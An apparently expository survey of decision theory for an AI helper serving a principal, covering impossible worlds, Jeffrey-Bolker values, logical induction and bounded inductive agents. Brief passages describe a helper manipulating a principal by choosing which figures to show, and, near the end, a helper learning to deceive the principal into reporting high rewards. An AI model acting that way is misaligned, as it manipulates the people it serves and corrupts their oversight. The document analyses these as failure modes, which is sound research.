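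In the programming language, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests, and no axiom connects them. An agent can therefore prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other without violating any axiom. To model someone who sees the connection, a theorist adds it to the agent's theory, the list of statements the agent treats as true at every world.

Bjorndahl and Halpern extend the approach from conditions to the actions themselves. Their basic actions have the form "make it true that φ", where φ is any statement in the agent's language. Such an action does not specify what else will change. For example, people who consider a $15 minimum wage may disagree about how many businesses would close. Bjorndahl and Halpern show that, under suitable axioms, the agent acts as if each action led to the nearest world where φ is true, and the agent's preferences determine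 what counts as nearest. In their framework, an agent can react differently to a rule that every citizen must receive at least $15 for each hour of work and a rule that every business owner must pay at least $15, even if the two rules are equivalent.

### Value without worlds

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in the 1960s that needs no worlds, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for it. Credences and values both attach to propositions. A proposition is what a statement claims, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and an action is a proposition that the agent can make true. The agent chooses the action with the highest value. If A and B are incompatible and do not both have credence 0, their values have to obey an averaging rule:

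V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose A has credence 0.2 and value 10, and B has credence 0.3 and value 0. Then "A or B" has value (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4.

Jeffrey and Bolker use the averaging rule as a constraint on values the agent already has. If there were worlds, the rule would follow from defining a proposition's value as the average utility of the worlds where it is true. In the mushroom example, "serve it and it is a death cap" has a value of −100, and the helper can use this figure without dividing the case further. If it later considers whether there is a hospital nearby, its values for "death cap near a hospital" and "death cap far from a hospital" must average to −100, or it has to revise something. Under Bolker's axioms, an agent can always split a proposition with a credence above 0 into more specific ones, so it never reaches a complete description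 of a world.

This flexibility limits what a helper can infer about the principal's credences from the principal's choices. Suppose A, B and C are mutually exclusive and cover every case. One principal gives them credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and values of 10, 0 and −4. Another gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and values of 6⅔, 0 and −5. By the averaging rule, both rank A first, then "A or B", then B, then "B or C", and C last, and they agree on every other combination too. The helper cannot tell from their preferences which principal it has. Bolker's results show that this ambiguity disappears only if the values are unbounded both above and below. Bounding the utilities prevents non-convergent sums but leaves the credences undetermined.

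### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. This view assumes that the possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, that utility is a function of these worlds, and that the function is computable. Demski rejects all three assumptions and considers his position conservative because it stays close to ordinary Bayesian theory.

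If utility is a function of physical configurations, everything the agent cares about has to be computed from a description of particles or fields. For a principal who values beauty, the function would have to include a beauty detector. Such a function also leaves no room for uncertainty about what is good once all the physical facts are known. Demski would rather start with what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have the same status, since the agent infers both from its experience.

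The third assumption excludes some simple preferences, although it seems natural because an agent has to be able to use its utility function. In Demski's example, an agent may push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, no matter when, and never pushing it is worth −10. A world can then be an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push. A program could search for a 1 and print 10 when it finds one. But if the string is all zeros, the program can never stop and print −10, because a 1 might still come. So no program can compute this utility function, even though the utility of the all-zeros world is clearly −10.

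More generally, a program that computes a utility to a given precision reads only finitely many digits before it stops, so the unread digits must not change the answer by more than the permitted error. Computable utility functions are therefore continuous and cannot represent the button preferences, which are discontinuous.

In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory the agent needs only a credence that the button will never be pushed, and doesn't have to evaluate an endless string. Suppose this credence starts at 1/2, and the agent's credences in a push on the first, second and third days are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, halving each day after that. The value of its situation is then 0. After one day without a push, the credence in "never" rises to 2/3 and the value falls to about −3.3. After two days, the credence is 4/5 and the value is −6. Pushing the button now is always worth 10, so the agent pushes it immediately.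 Each step takes only a little arithmetic, although the utility function is uncomputable.

With just two worlds, "pushed at some time" and "never pushed", the utility function is trivial, so a critic could reply that the uncomputability comes from a poor choice of worlds. But the agent sees only whether somebody pushed the button today, and it could not work out what to expect tomorrow from a world that specified only "pushed at some time".

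Demski does not claim to have solved the logical puzzle that inspired the example, which is how an agent can know whether it will ever stop procrastinating. He also admits that the values of propositions can be extremely hard to calculate if the prior is complicated. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory removes the need to evaluate whole worlds, but the agent must still find credences and values that obey the averaging rule.

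### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, argues in a review of Demski's post that the example works only because its credences are so simple. She imagines that coin flips select a random program at the beginning of time, and that somebody pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability of any finite record of days is computable. One can find the chance of a hundred days without a push by running the programs for a hundred steps, because they can read only finitely many coin flips in that time.

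The chance that anybody ever pushes the button, however, equals the probability that a random program halts. This number is known as Chaitin's constant, or Ω, and no program can compute it. Running programs for longer gives better lower bounds on Ω, but no general method shows how close they are. The situation is worth 20Ω − 10 on Demski's scale, so a helper that could exchange it for a sure payoff of 3 would need to know whether Ω is greater than 0.65. The helper might not be able to calculate the value it needs, even though it has a computable distribution and does not have to evaluate any world.

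Kosoy also doubts that a theory of rational agents needs uncomputable utility functions, since researchers do not yet fully understand the computable ones. Restricting the theory to computable utility functions would let a program approximate expected utility to any precision, provided the distribution over endless strings is also computable, because only finitely many days make an appreciable difference. The restriction may also exclude few real principals. Someone who wants the button pushed "eventually" may accept a deadline a thousand years away, and any deadline makes the utility computable.

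Demski responds to doubts about such preferences by saying that he wants a theory broad enough not to rule out preferences people might have. He has acknowledged that he presented a false dichotomy, since one can drop worlds without giving up computability. Because values are difficult to calculate, he replaces exact values with estimates from logical induction, which must be hard to exploit but need not be correct. By his own account, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever if waiting had some benefit, while remaining fairly confident that it would eventually push it. Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem. Her example shows that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory alone does not make values computable, so Demski's position depends on how good the estimates are.

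### One plan under two descriptions

Suppose a principal with lung cancer prefers surgery after reading the survival figures and radiation after reading the mortality figures. The helper has to arrange one treatment. In the standard theory, both sets of figures describe the same worlds, so no single set of utilities over those worlds can produce both rankings. A helper that ignores this conflict can get whichever answer it prefers by choosing which figures to show.

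With impossible worlds, the helper can treat the reversal as a mistake in reasoning. The principal may give some credence to worlds where 90 patients out of 100 live but it is not true that 10 die. The helper knows these worlds are impossible and gives them a credence of 0, just as it ignores the belief that a hammer will work on concrete. It can then use the principal's utilities at the remaining worlds. But these utilities are hard to find, because Lipman's theorem allows many different representations of the same choices. Constructive decision theory has a similar problem. The helper can add "90 live if and only if 10 die" to its model of the principal's theory, but this does not show whether the principal would then choose surgery or radiation.

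If there is time, the helper can explain that the descriptions are equivalent and ask again. The principal will probably settle on one treatment, but might still rank the descriptions differently while accepting that they are equivalent. Lipman mentions this possibility and sets it aside, since the impossible worlds in his theory represent equivalences that an agent fails to recognise. Here the principal recognises the equivalence, so the helper has no mistake to correct.

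The Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers less help with such a principal. It allows two descriptions to have different values if they are equivalent only because of some fact the principal is unsure about. But it treats logically equivalent statements as one proposition with one value, so it still assumes logical omniscience even though it does without worlds. The same limit applies to the helper, which may need to value two descriptions of a plan differently until it discovers that they are logically equivalent.

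## Logical induction: estimating a utility that has not been computed

A helper may have to act before it discovers that two descriptions of a plan are equivalent, or before a slow program outputs the number that determines which plan is better. Until then, it needs sensible credences in logical statements, even though later computation will overturn some of them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such credences and an algorithm that meets it. The standard requires that nobody with limited computing power could make unlimited money by betting against the credences, but it allows them to violate the laws of probability at any given time.

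### A market in logical statements

The proposal treats credences as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the helper has a credence of 0.7 that a program outputs 1, it must be willing both to buy and to sell shares in that statement at 70 cents. The helper issues a new list of prices every "day", which is a stage of computation, and it may compute for longer on each successive day.

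Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that adds to a list of established statements. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The obvious proof of a slow program's output is a record of the entire run, so the output appears on the list very late, and good prices have to reflect it before then.

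A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first statement, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. Its four shares are worth $4, and it owes at most $1 on the conjecture, so it gains at least 53 cents whether or not the conjecture is true.

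A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the twenty shares are worth at least $10 together.

The theory measures a trader's success by the value of its cash and shares in every world that is still plausible. A world is plausible if it assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in a way that agrees with the list so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds are impossible, but the helper has not yet ruled them out, so they resemble Hacking's personal possibilities. A trader exploits the market if its losses in these worlds never exceed some fixed amount but its gains can grow beyond any limit as the days pass.

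A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if its computing time on day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ + 100.

This criterion is weaker than the requirement in the Dutch book argument. A bookmaker who has looked up a distant digit of π can still sell the helper a worthless ticket for 10 cents. The criterion permits any finite number of such losses and excludes only a strategy that could keep winning forever at limited risk.

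### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to find prices at which the traders make almost no money, but the traders' orders depend on the prices. If a trader bought a statement whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sold it otherwise, no price would stop it from trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither at some price in between.

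Suppose one trader orders 0.9 − p shares of a statement at price p and another orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The algorithm gives the first trader a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.25. Their combined order is 0.5(0.9 − p) + 0.25(0.3 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7, so the algorithm sets the price at 70 cents.

With many statements, the orders for one may depend on the prices of the others. A rule can adjust all the prices together by adding to each the number of shares the traders would buy, then raising any result below 0 to 0 and lowering any result above 1 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the traders buy only shares that cost a full dollar and sell only shares that cost nothing, so they cannot profit in any world. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists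 of fractions until the traders' combined profit on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. This keeps their total profit below $1.

The algorithm must also prevent one trader's losses from cancelling out another's gains. It numbers all the efficiently computable traders and creates versions of each with different budgets. The version with budget b scales down any trade that could bring its losses above b dollars in a plausible world. Trader number k with budget b joins on day k, with weight 2^(−k−b). The total weighted losses of all versions cannot exceed $2. If a trader could exploit the market, its gains would eventually outweigh these losses, however small its weight, and the combined profit would grow without limit. But the combined profit stays below $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

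The proof works however the traders are numbered, but the numbering affects the prices on a particular day. If the two traders above swapped weights, the price would be 50 cents instead of 70. In the two-plan example, that would switch the helper from plan A to plan B.

### From prices to expected utilities

A single price is enough if a plan's utility has only two possible values. For other cases, Garrabrant and colleagues consider any quantity X between 0 and 1 whose definition provably fixes a single value, such as the output of a program that nobody has run. The estimate of X with precision k is

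E_k(X) = (1/k) × Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} P("X > i/k")

This is the average price of the k statements "X > 0", "X > 1/k", and so on up to "X > (k−1)/k". The larger X is, the more of these statements are true.

Suppose plan A can now have any utility from −10 to 10, depending on the program's output. The helper puts this on a scale from 0 to 1 by defining X as (utility + 10)/20. With k = 4 it needs four prices:

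| Statement | Meaning for plan A | Price |
|---|---|---|
| X > 0 | utility above −10 | 0.95 |
| X > 1/4 | utility above −5 | 0.70 |
| X > 1/2 | utility above 0 | 0.60 |
| X > 3/4 | utility above 5 | 0.30 |

The average price is 2.55/4 = 0.6375. On the original scale this is 20 × 0.6375 − 10 = 2.75, just above the 2 that plan B is certain to give.

This is not yet a good reason to choose plan A, because the grid is too coarse. Even with consistent prices, the formula can overestimate X by up to 1/k, which is 5 points of utility when k = 4. Plan B's utility of 2 corresponds to X = 0.6, which exceeds three of the four thresholds, so the formula values plan B at 5. With k = 100, the overestimate is at most 0.2 points. In the theorems, k increases by one each day, so this error shrinks toward zero.

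The average of prices always lies between 0 and 1. A more obvious formula would multiply the lower end of each interval by the price of the statement that X lies in that interval, then add the results. This sum can exceed 1, because an inductor's prices may not yet reflect the fact that X can be in only one interval. If it priced both "X is in the third quarter" and "X is in the top quarter" at 0.9, the formula would give at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.125, although X cannot exceed 1.

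The original plan A is worth either 10 or −10, so X is either 1 or 0 and the four statements are equivalent. If each has a price of 0.7, the estimate of X is 0.7 and the plan's estimated utility is 4, which is the value we could not get from possible worlds. The formula also applies if the helper is uncertain about its own utility function, as long as it has a definition that determines the function.

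### What the prices eventually get right

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many theorems about logical inductors, nearly all by showing that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a fairly simple trader could exploit them. The theorems that a helper would most rely on hold only in the limit. The errors shrink towards zero as the days go by, but may be large on any particular day.

Every price converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could keep buying one share at the low price and selling it at the high price, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. The estimate of X therefore converges to an ordinary expected value, an average over consistent worlds. If X is the output of a program that eventually halts, X has the same value in all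 of those worlds, and the estimate converges to that value.

Expectations also become linear over time. If the helper can prove that Z = aX + bY, its estimate of Z approaches a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y. If the principal's utility is 0.7 times a measure of health plus 0.3 times a measure of savings, the helper could estimate the two parts separately, though at first their weighted sum might not match its estimate of the whole. The probabilities it assigns to "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" may also differ at first, but they must converge if the two statements are provably equivalent.

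Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive, and without this the results above would be of little use. Suppose a program takes much longer to run on each successive number and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each n, the statement "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but has a very long proof. The theorem on provable patterns implies that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1, even if the nth run takes vastly longer than n days. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share priced well below a dollar, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. A helper that has to evaluate a long series of plans could similarly learn that they all meet some standard before it finishes evaluating the later ones.

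When no quick method can predict which statements in a series are true, the price of each new statement approaches the fraction that are true. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position is already too large to write out. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents while there is no proof either way. The credence of 0.7 in the two-plan example could arise in the same way, if the program belongs to a long series in which 70% of programs output 1 and there is no quick way to tell which ones.

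The prices are also well calibrated if the proportion of true statements at a given price converges over time. About 80% of the statements priced at about 80 cents are then true. The proportion may not converge if many statements depend on one hard question. For example, suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and those in each group are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each statement, but after a billion true statements in a row, the prices look badly calibrated. A helper would be in this position if most of its recent plans depended on the same unsolved problem.

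### Trusting its own later estimates

A helper that postpones a decision to compute more relies on its later estimates being better than its current ones. By one theorem, the inductor's current price for a statement approaches its current estimate of the later price. The test in the two-plan example satisfied this condition, because the credences it could lead to averaged 0.7, which was the credence before the test.

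This balance alone does not amount to trust. In the shorter 2017 version of their work, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that has a credence of 0.5 in a statement and is certain that its later credence will be 0 if the statement is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence is 0.5, the same as its present one, but it should ignore its later self. A further theorem rules out this pattern for logical inductors. Roughly, conditional on its later price for a statement being above 0.9, an inductor's current price for that statement approaches at least 0.9.

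The word "roughly" allows for one exception, illustrated by the statement "tomorrow's price of this statement will be below 50 cents". If the inductor knew that tomorrow's price would be exactly 50 cents, it should be sure the statement is false, whatever its later self believes. The theorem therefore lets the inductor know its later prices only to within a small error.

The helper can also make useful forecasts about a principal who acts against them. Suppose it is provable that the principal will accept a gift exactly if the helper's announced credence that it will accept is below 0.5. Over a series of such gifts, the helper's credence gets so close to 0.5 that no quick trader can tell whether it is slightly above or below. The principal can still act against each forecast, but no such trader can make unlimited money from the helper's errors.

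### No guarantee before the deadline

None of these results ensures a good price on the day the helper has to act. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. The market could price every statement at 50 cents for the first trillion days and still meet the criterion.

A helper cannot, in general, calculate when its prices will become reliable, because no program can do this for every statement. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the statement were provable. Two searches run at once would then decide whether any statement is provable. One would look for a proof, and the other would look, across smaller and smaller margins, for a price that is outside the margin after the computed day. If the statement is provable,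 the first search succeeds. If it is not, the second succeeds, because logical inductors never become certain of an unprovable statement and so the limiting price is below 1. But no program can decide provability for every statement of arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. Each day it simulates more traders and searches for prices by brute force, checking every combination of "true" and "false" for the statements they trade. The number of combinations can double with each added statement, so the search has the same difficulty as the original sum over worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is uncomputable but resembles practical methods that combine the advice of many experts and reward the accurate ones.

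The algorithm also spreads its computation over all the statements that appear in its traders' strategies. A good method would concentrate on the statements that matter to the decision and stop once the choice was clear.

Some sentences remain uncertain even in the limit. If a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this, the price of "it will halt eventually" stays above 0 forever. The inductor does learn not to expect the program to halt within any period that a computable function can specify. This helps explain how Demski's agent could put off pushing its button forever while remaining fairly confident that it would push it some day. No finite number of days without a push can refute the forecast that the agent will eventually push the button, even though each of those days refutes a forecast about that day.

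The criterion may be too demanding as well as too slow to satisfy. A fairly fast program can compute the nth binary digit of π, so some trader can compute it on day n. The inductor's price for "the nth binary digit is 1" must therefore approach 1 when the digit is 1 and 0 when it is 0. A sensible person would stay at 50% until they had some reason to work out the digit, but the inductor has to match every efficient trader in case one of them bets on the digits. It also cannot ignore traders that come late in the numbering, because a gain that grows without limit still grows without limit when divided by a huge number.

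One remedy would be to protect the market only against faster traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that limiting traders to, for example, n² steps would give less capable inductors that run in less time. Another remedy would be to consider only traders with short descriptions. The inductor would then learn simple patterns but might miss complicated ones. The example of π would remain, because a short program computes its digits. Any such restriction also gives up the guarantees for patterns that only the excluded traders could detect.

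### The five-and-ten problem

Even with perfect prices, the helper still needs a rule for choosing. The natural rule is still to maximize expected utility, using conditional prices in place of conditional credences. The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent.

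This rule can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem, the earlier choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Garrabrant has described how a logical inductor can lead an agent to take the $5 even without a self-fulfilling proof.

Suppose the helper faces the choice every day. One morning, the price of "the helper takes the $10 and gets $10" is 0.01 cents, and the price of "the helper takes the $10 and gets nothing" is 0.09 cents. The helper therefore estimates only a 1/10 probability of getting the money if it takes the $10. It values that option at $1, so it takes the $5. Both statements are then false that day, so the result doesn't show that their relative prices were wrong.

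A trader that understands the situation can sell the second statement, but it earns only 0.09 cents per share. If both prices halve every day, a trader that sells one share a day will never earn more than 0.18 cents in total, so it does not exploit the market. The nine-to-one ratio between the prices can last forever, and the helper will take the $5 every day. The theorems guarantee that both prices approach 0, which is correct because the helper never takes the $10, but they do not guarantee a sensible ratio between the prices.

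Whether the helper falls into this trap depends on the order of the traders. If the traders with the largest weights initially push the estimate for the $10 below $5, the helper leaves the $10 alone and those traders never lose money on their mistake. With a different order, the helper might take the $10 on the first day and soon learn what it is worth.

The helper could escape by taking the $10 at random on, say, 1% of days. The price of "the helper takes the $10" would then stay near 1 cent, and traders could earn unlimited money by correcting the estimate. But random actions may have different results from routine ones, and some actions are too dangerous to try. A helper that wrongly believes a mushroom is deadly could correct its belief by serving the mushroom occasionally, but the same policy would also have it serve real death caps.

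Another response is to treat the order of the traders as a preference. An agent that takes the $5 every day, whatever else it learns, behaves as if it preferred $5 to $10. On this view, it is a mistake to describe the agent with a utility function that values the $10 more. Different orders would correspond to different characters, all of them rational by the criterion. This may be a reasonable way to describe an agent that acts only for itself. But it does not help a principal who wants the $10, because the preference comes from an arbitrary numbering inside the helper, not from the principal's utilities.

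A more radical proposal is to do without a separate rule for choosing. An inductor could be connected to a machine that makes certain statements true whenever their prices are high, so that an arm moves left when the price of "the arm will move left" is high. The inductor can learn that these statements come true because it believes them, and statements of this kind could be defined as its actions. Its goals would then be statements that it considers likely and whose likelihood depends on its beliefs about its actions. One difficulty is that some statements fit this definition of an action without being actions in the ordinary sense. Another arises if having a choice means being uncertain about what one will do, because an inductor loses much of this uncertainty as its prices settle and it approaches its ideal. This definition of goals also does nothing to make a helper's goals match the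 principal's preferences.

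## Bounded inductive agents: following advice that keeps its promises

A helper that compares options by their conditional prices may never take a $10 bill, because it never learns that it has undervalued the bill. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes an agent that avoids this problem. The agent has a long list of rules that each recommend an option and promise a reward. It tries out rules that promise more than it expects to get, and follows the ones whose promises hold up. It does not estimate what untaken options would bring or average over possible worlds.

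### Promises, tests and records

The agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each a finite set of options. In round t, the agent chooses an option, announces an estimate e_t of the reward it will receive, and then observes the actual reward r_t. Estimates and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what rewards the other options would have given. The agent aims for a high reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

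A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward h_t, also between 0 and 1. The agent's list might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within a certain time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions, no overestimation and coverage.

No overestimation means that the average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds eventually stays below any given positive number as T grows. This condition is weak by itself, since an agent that always picks the worst option and estimates 0 meets it.

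Coverage limits the agent's freedom to ignore good advice. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. If M is a set of such rounds, the hypothesis has this record after T rounds:

record_T = Σ_{t in M, t ≤ T} (r_t − h_t)

The agent covers the hypothesis if the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or if the hypothesis's record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. A finite number of tests can lower a record by only a finite amount, so the agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects.

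Promises let the agent compare hypotheses that it tests on different occasions. Suppose each option is a number and pays exactly that amount. One rule always takes the largest number. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first rule when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the rules earn 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. But a hypothesis that uses the first rule can promise 0.4 when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.9 when they are 0.6 and 0.9. It would keep both promises, so the agent could not go on rejecting it.

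### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has wealth, which starts at 0 and grows by a small allowance every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses therefore bet on the agent's rewards, unlike the traders in a logical inductor, which bet on the truth of statements.

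For example, a helper might cook dinner every evening and receive the principal's rating of the meal as its reward. One hypothesis recommends soup and promises a reward of 0.6, while another recommends fish and promises 0.9. The principal always rates soup at 0.6 and fish at 0.3. The soup hypothesis begins this example with a wealth of 0.70 and the fish hypothesis with 0.80, and each receives an allowance of 0.05 per round.

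| Round | Soup bid | Fish bid | Meal | Reward | Soup wealth afterwards | Fish wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | fish | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | soup | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | soup | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.65 | fish | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.35 |

In round 1 the fish hypothesis pays 0.80 and gets back only 0.30. It cannot outbid soup again until round 8, when its allowance has built up. The helper's estimate is below 0.9 in every round, so the helper rejects the fish hypothesis every time, even when it serves fish. This is justified because the hypothesis's record is −0.6 after the first test, −1.2 after the second, and keeps falling.

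If the allowance stayed at 0.05, the helper would serve fish every seventh evening forever and overestimate the reward by 0.35 each time. The total allowance per round must therefore shrink towards zero. But the allowance for each hypothesis must add up to infinity over all rounds, or a few unlucky tests could permanently exclude a good one. An allowance of 1/(t × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round t meets both requirements.

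The auction takes much less computation than the logical induction algorithm because it doesn't search through combinations of "true" and "false". The agent can add hypotheses gradually, so it handles only finitely many at a time. Its computing time exceeds the time limit for the hypotheses by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Some extra time is unavoidable, because a hypothesis that could compute the agent's choice could recommend a different option and promise 1 in every round, and the agent would keep rejecting it without ever testing it.

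### What the agent learns

Suppose that in every round t the agent can quickly compute a number L_t and identify an option whose reward is at least L_t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of the L_t. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_t always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least L_t. Because the agent does not overestimate its rewards, the bound on its average reward follows.

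This result solves the five-and-ten problem. If $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5, the hypothesis "take the $10" can promise a reward of 1, and following it always yields that reward. The agent therefore ends up taking the $10 in almost every round.

A similar theorem covers lotteries, including deterministic ones that the agent cannot predict. In the two-plan example, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, plan A gives 1 or 0 depending on the output of a slow program, and plan B gives 0.6. Suppose each round brings a new program, 70% of the programs output 1, and the agent cannot tell which ones in time. A hypothesis that recommends plan A and promises 0.69 exceeds its promise by 0.01 per test on average. Its record grows without limit, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The same is true for promises of 0.699, 0.6999 and so on. The agent's average reward must therefore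 reach at least 0.7, which requires choosing plan A almost always but doesn't require a credence about any particular program.

The theory also works when an option's value depends on the agent's own choice. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent could not always take the better option, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would pay more. A bounded inductive agent learns to take the first option.

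In many theories of learning, an agent is judged by its regret, which is how much more reward it could have got by choosing differently. In this example, an agent that sensibly takes the 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 in every round. It could reduce its regret by randomizing, if its environment could not predict the result, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require this. They also show that minimizing regret can lower an agent's reward. Suppose an agent chooses the first option with probability p, the first option gives 0.25 + p/2, and the second always gives p/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75, but has a regret of 0.25 because the second would have given 1. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but gets only 0.25.

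Like the theorems about logical induction, these results hold only in the limit, so they do not guarantee a good choice in any particular round.

### Two agents that learn about each other

When two bounded inductive agents play a game against each other in every round, each will eventually average at least its maximin payoff, the most it can secure whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are bounded inductive agents whose play comes as close to it as one likes.

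In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players might get 0.75 if they cooperate and 0.25 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. A player gets more by defecting in any single round, whatever the other player does, yet two such agents can learn to cooperate in almost every round. In Oesterheld and colleagues' construction, the players coordinate their occasional tests of hypotheses. When one player tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1, the other defects too. The tester then gets only 0.25, which worsens the hypothesis's record.

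The same freedom allows agents with identical interests to do badly. Suppose a helper and a principal each choose one of two doors, and both get 1 if the doors match and 0 otherwise. Neither can guarantee itself more than 0 alone, so the theorem allows them to choose the same door only about a tenth of the time.

### When the reward is late, wrong or missing

For a helper, the natural reward is the principal's satisfaction with the latest choice, which the principal may not report immediately. If every report arrives within a fixed number of rounds, both conditions still hold when the auction is changed so that the winner pays its bid at once and receives the reward when the report arrives. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the total overestimate still cannot exceed the total allowance. Outstanding rewards can change a record only by a limited amount. If the delays keep growing,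 coverage may fail, because a good hypothesis can run out of wealth while it waits for rewards.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows how growing delays can mislead a learner. As in the earlier calibration example, predictions come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each group depends on one fair coin, which the forecasters see only after making that group's predictions. The penalty is the squared error, so the best forecast, 50%, always gets a penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who is always certain of heads gets 0 or 1. But each new group makes up about nine-tenths of all the predictions so far, so whenever its coin lands heads, the overconfident forecaster's average penalty is at most about 0.1, which looks better than 0.25. To fix this, Garrabrant and colleagues score only some predictions, each made after the forecaster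 has learned the result of the previous scored one. Their algorithm converges to the best forecasts if one of its forecasters already makes them, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

The principal's satisfaction may also depend on many choices together, but the auction rewards each choice separately. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers letting hypotheses buy the right to a later reward. Suppose a plan pays 15 if a coin flipped halfway through lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, so a hypothesis should be willing to pay 10 for it. If the owner must sell to any higher bidder, a rival can offer slightly more than 10 after heads and nothing after tails. The first hypothesis then gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of about 7.5, so a worse plan that pays a certain 8 can win the auction. If owners may refuse to sell, a hypothesis that starts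 out rich can keep better ones out for a long time.

If the principal's reports are inaccurate, the theorems still hold, but only for the reported rewards. If the helper can deceive the principal into reporting a reward of 1, a hypothesis that recommends the deception will keep its promises, and the helper will learn to follow such advice.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that no agent can be sure of doing well when there are no limits on how rewards can be misreported. Any set of true rewards can be reversed, so that each reward r becomes 1 − r, and a different pattern of misreporting will produce the same reports. The agent acts the same way in both cases, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, a robot's reward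 sensor may give perfect readings in the shower because water has short-circuited it. Without further information, the robot cannot tell whether to distrust those readings or the ones it gets when it bakes a cake.

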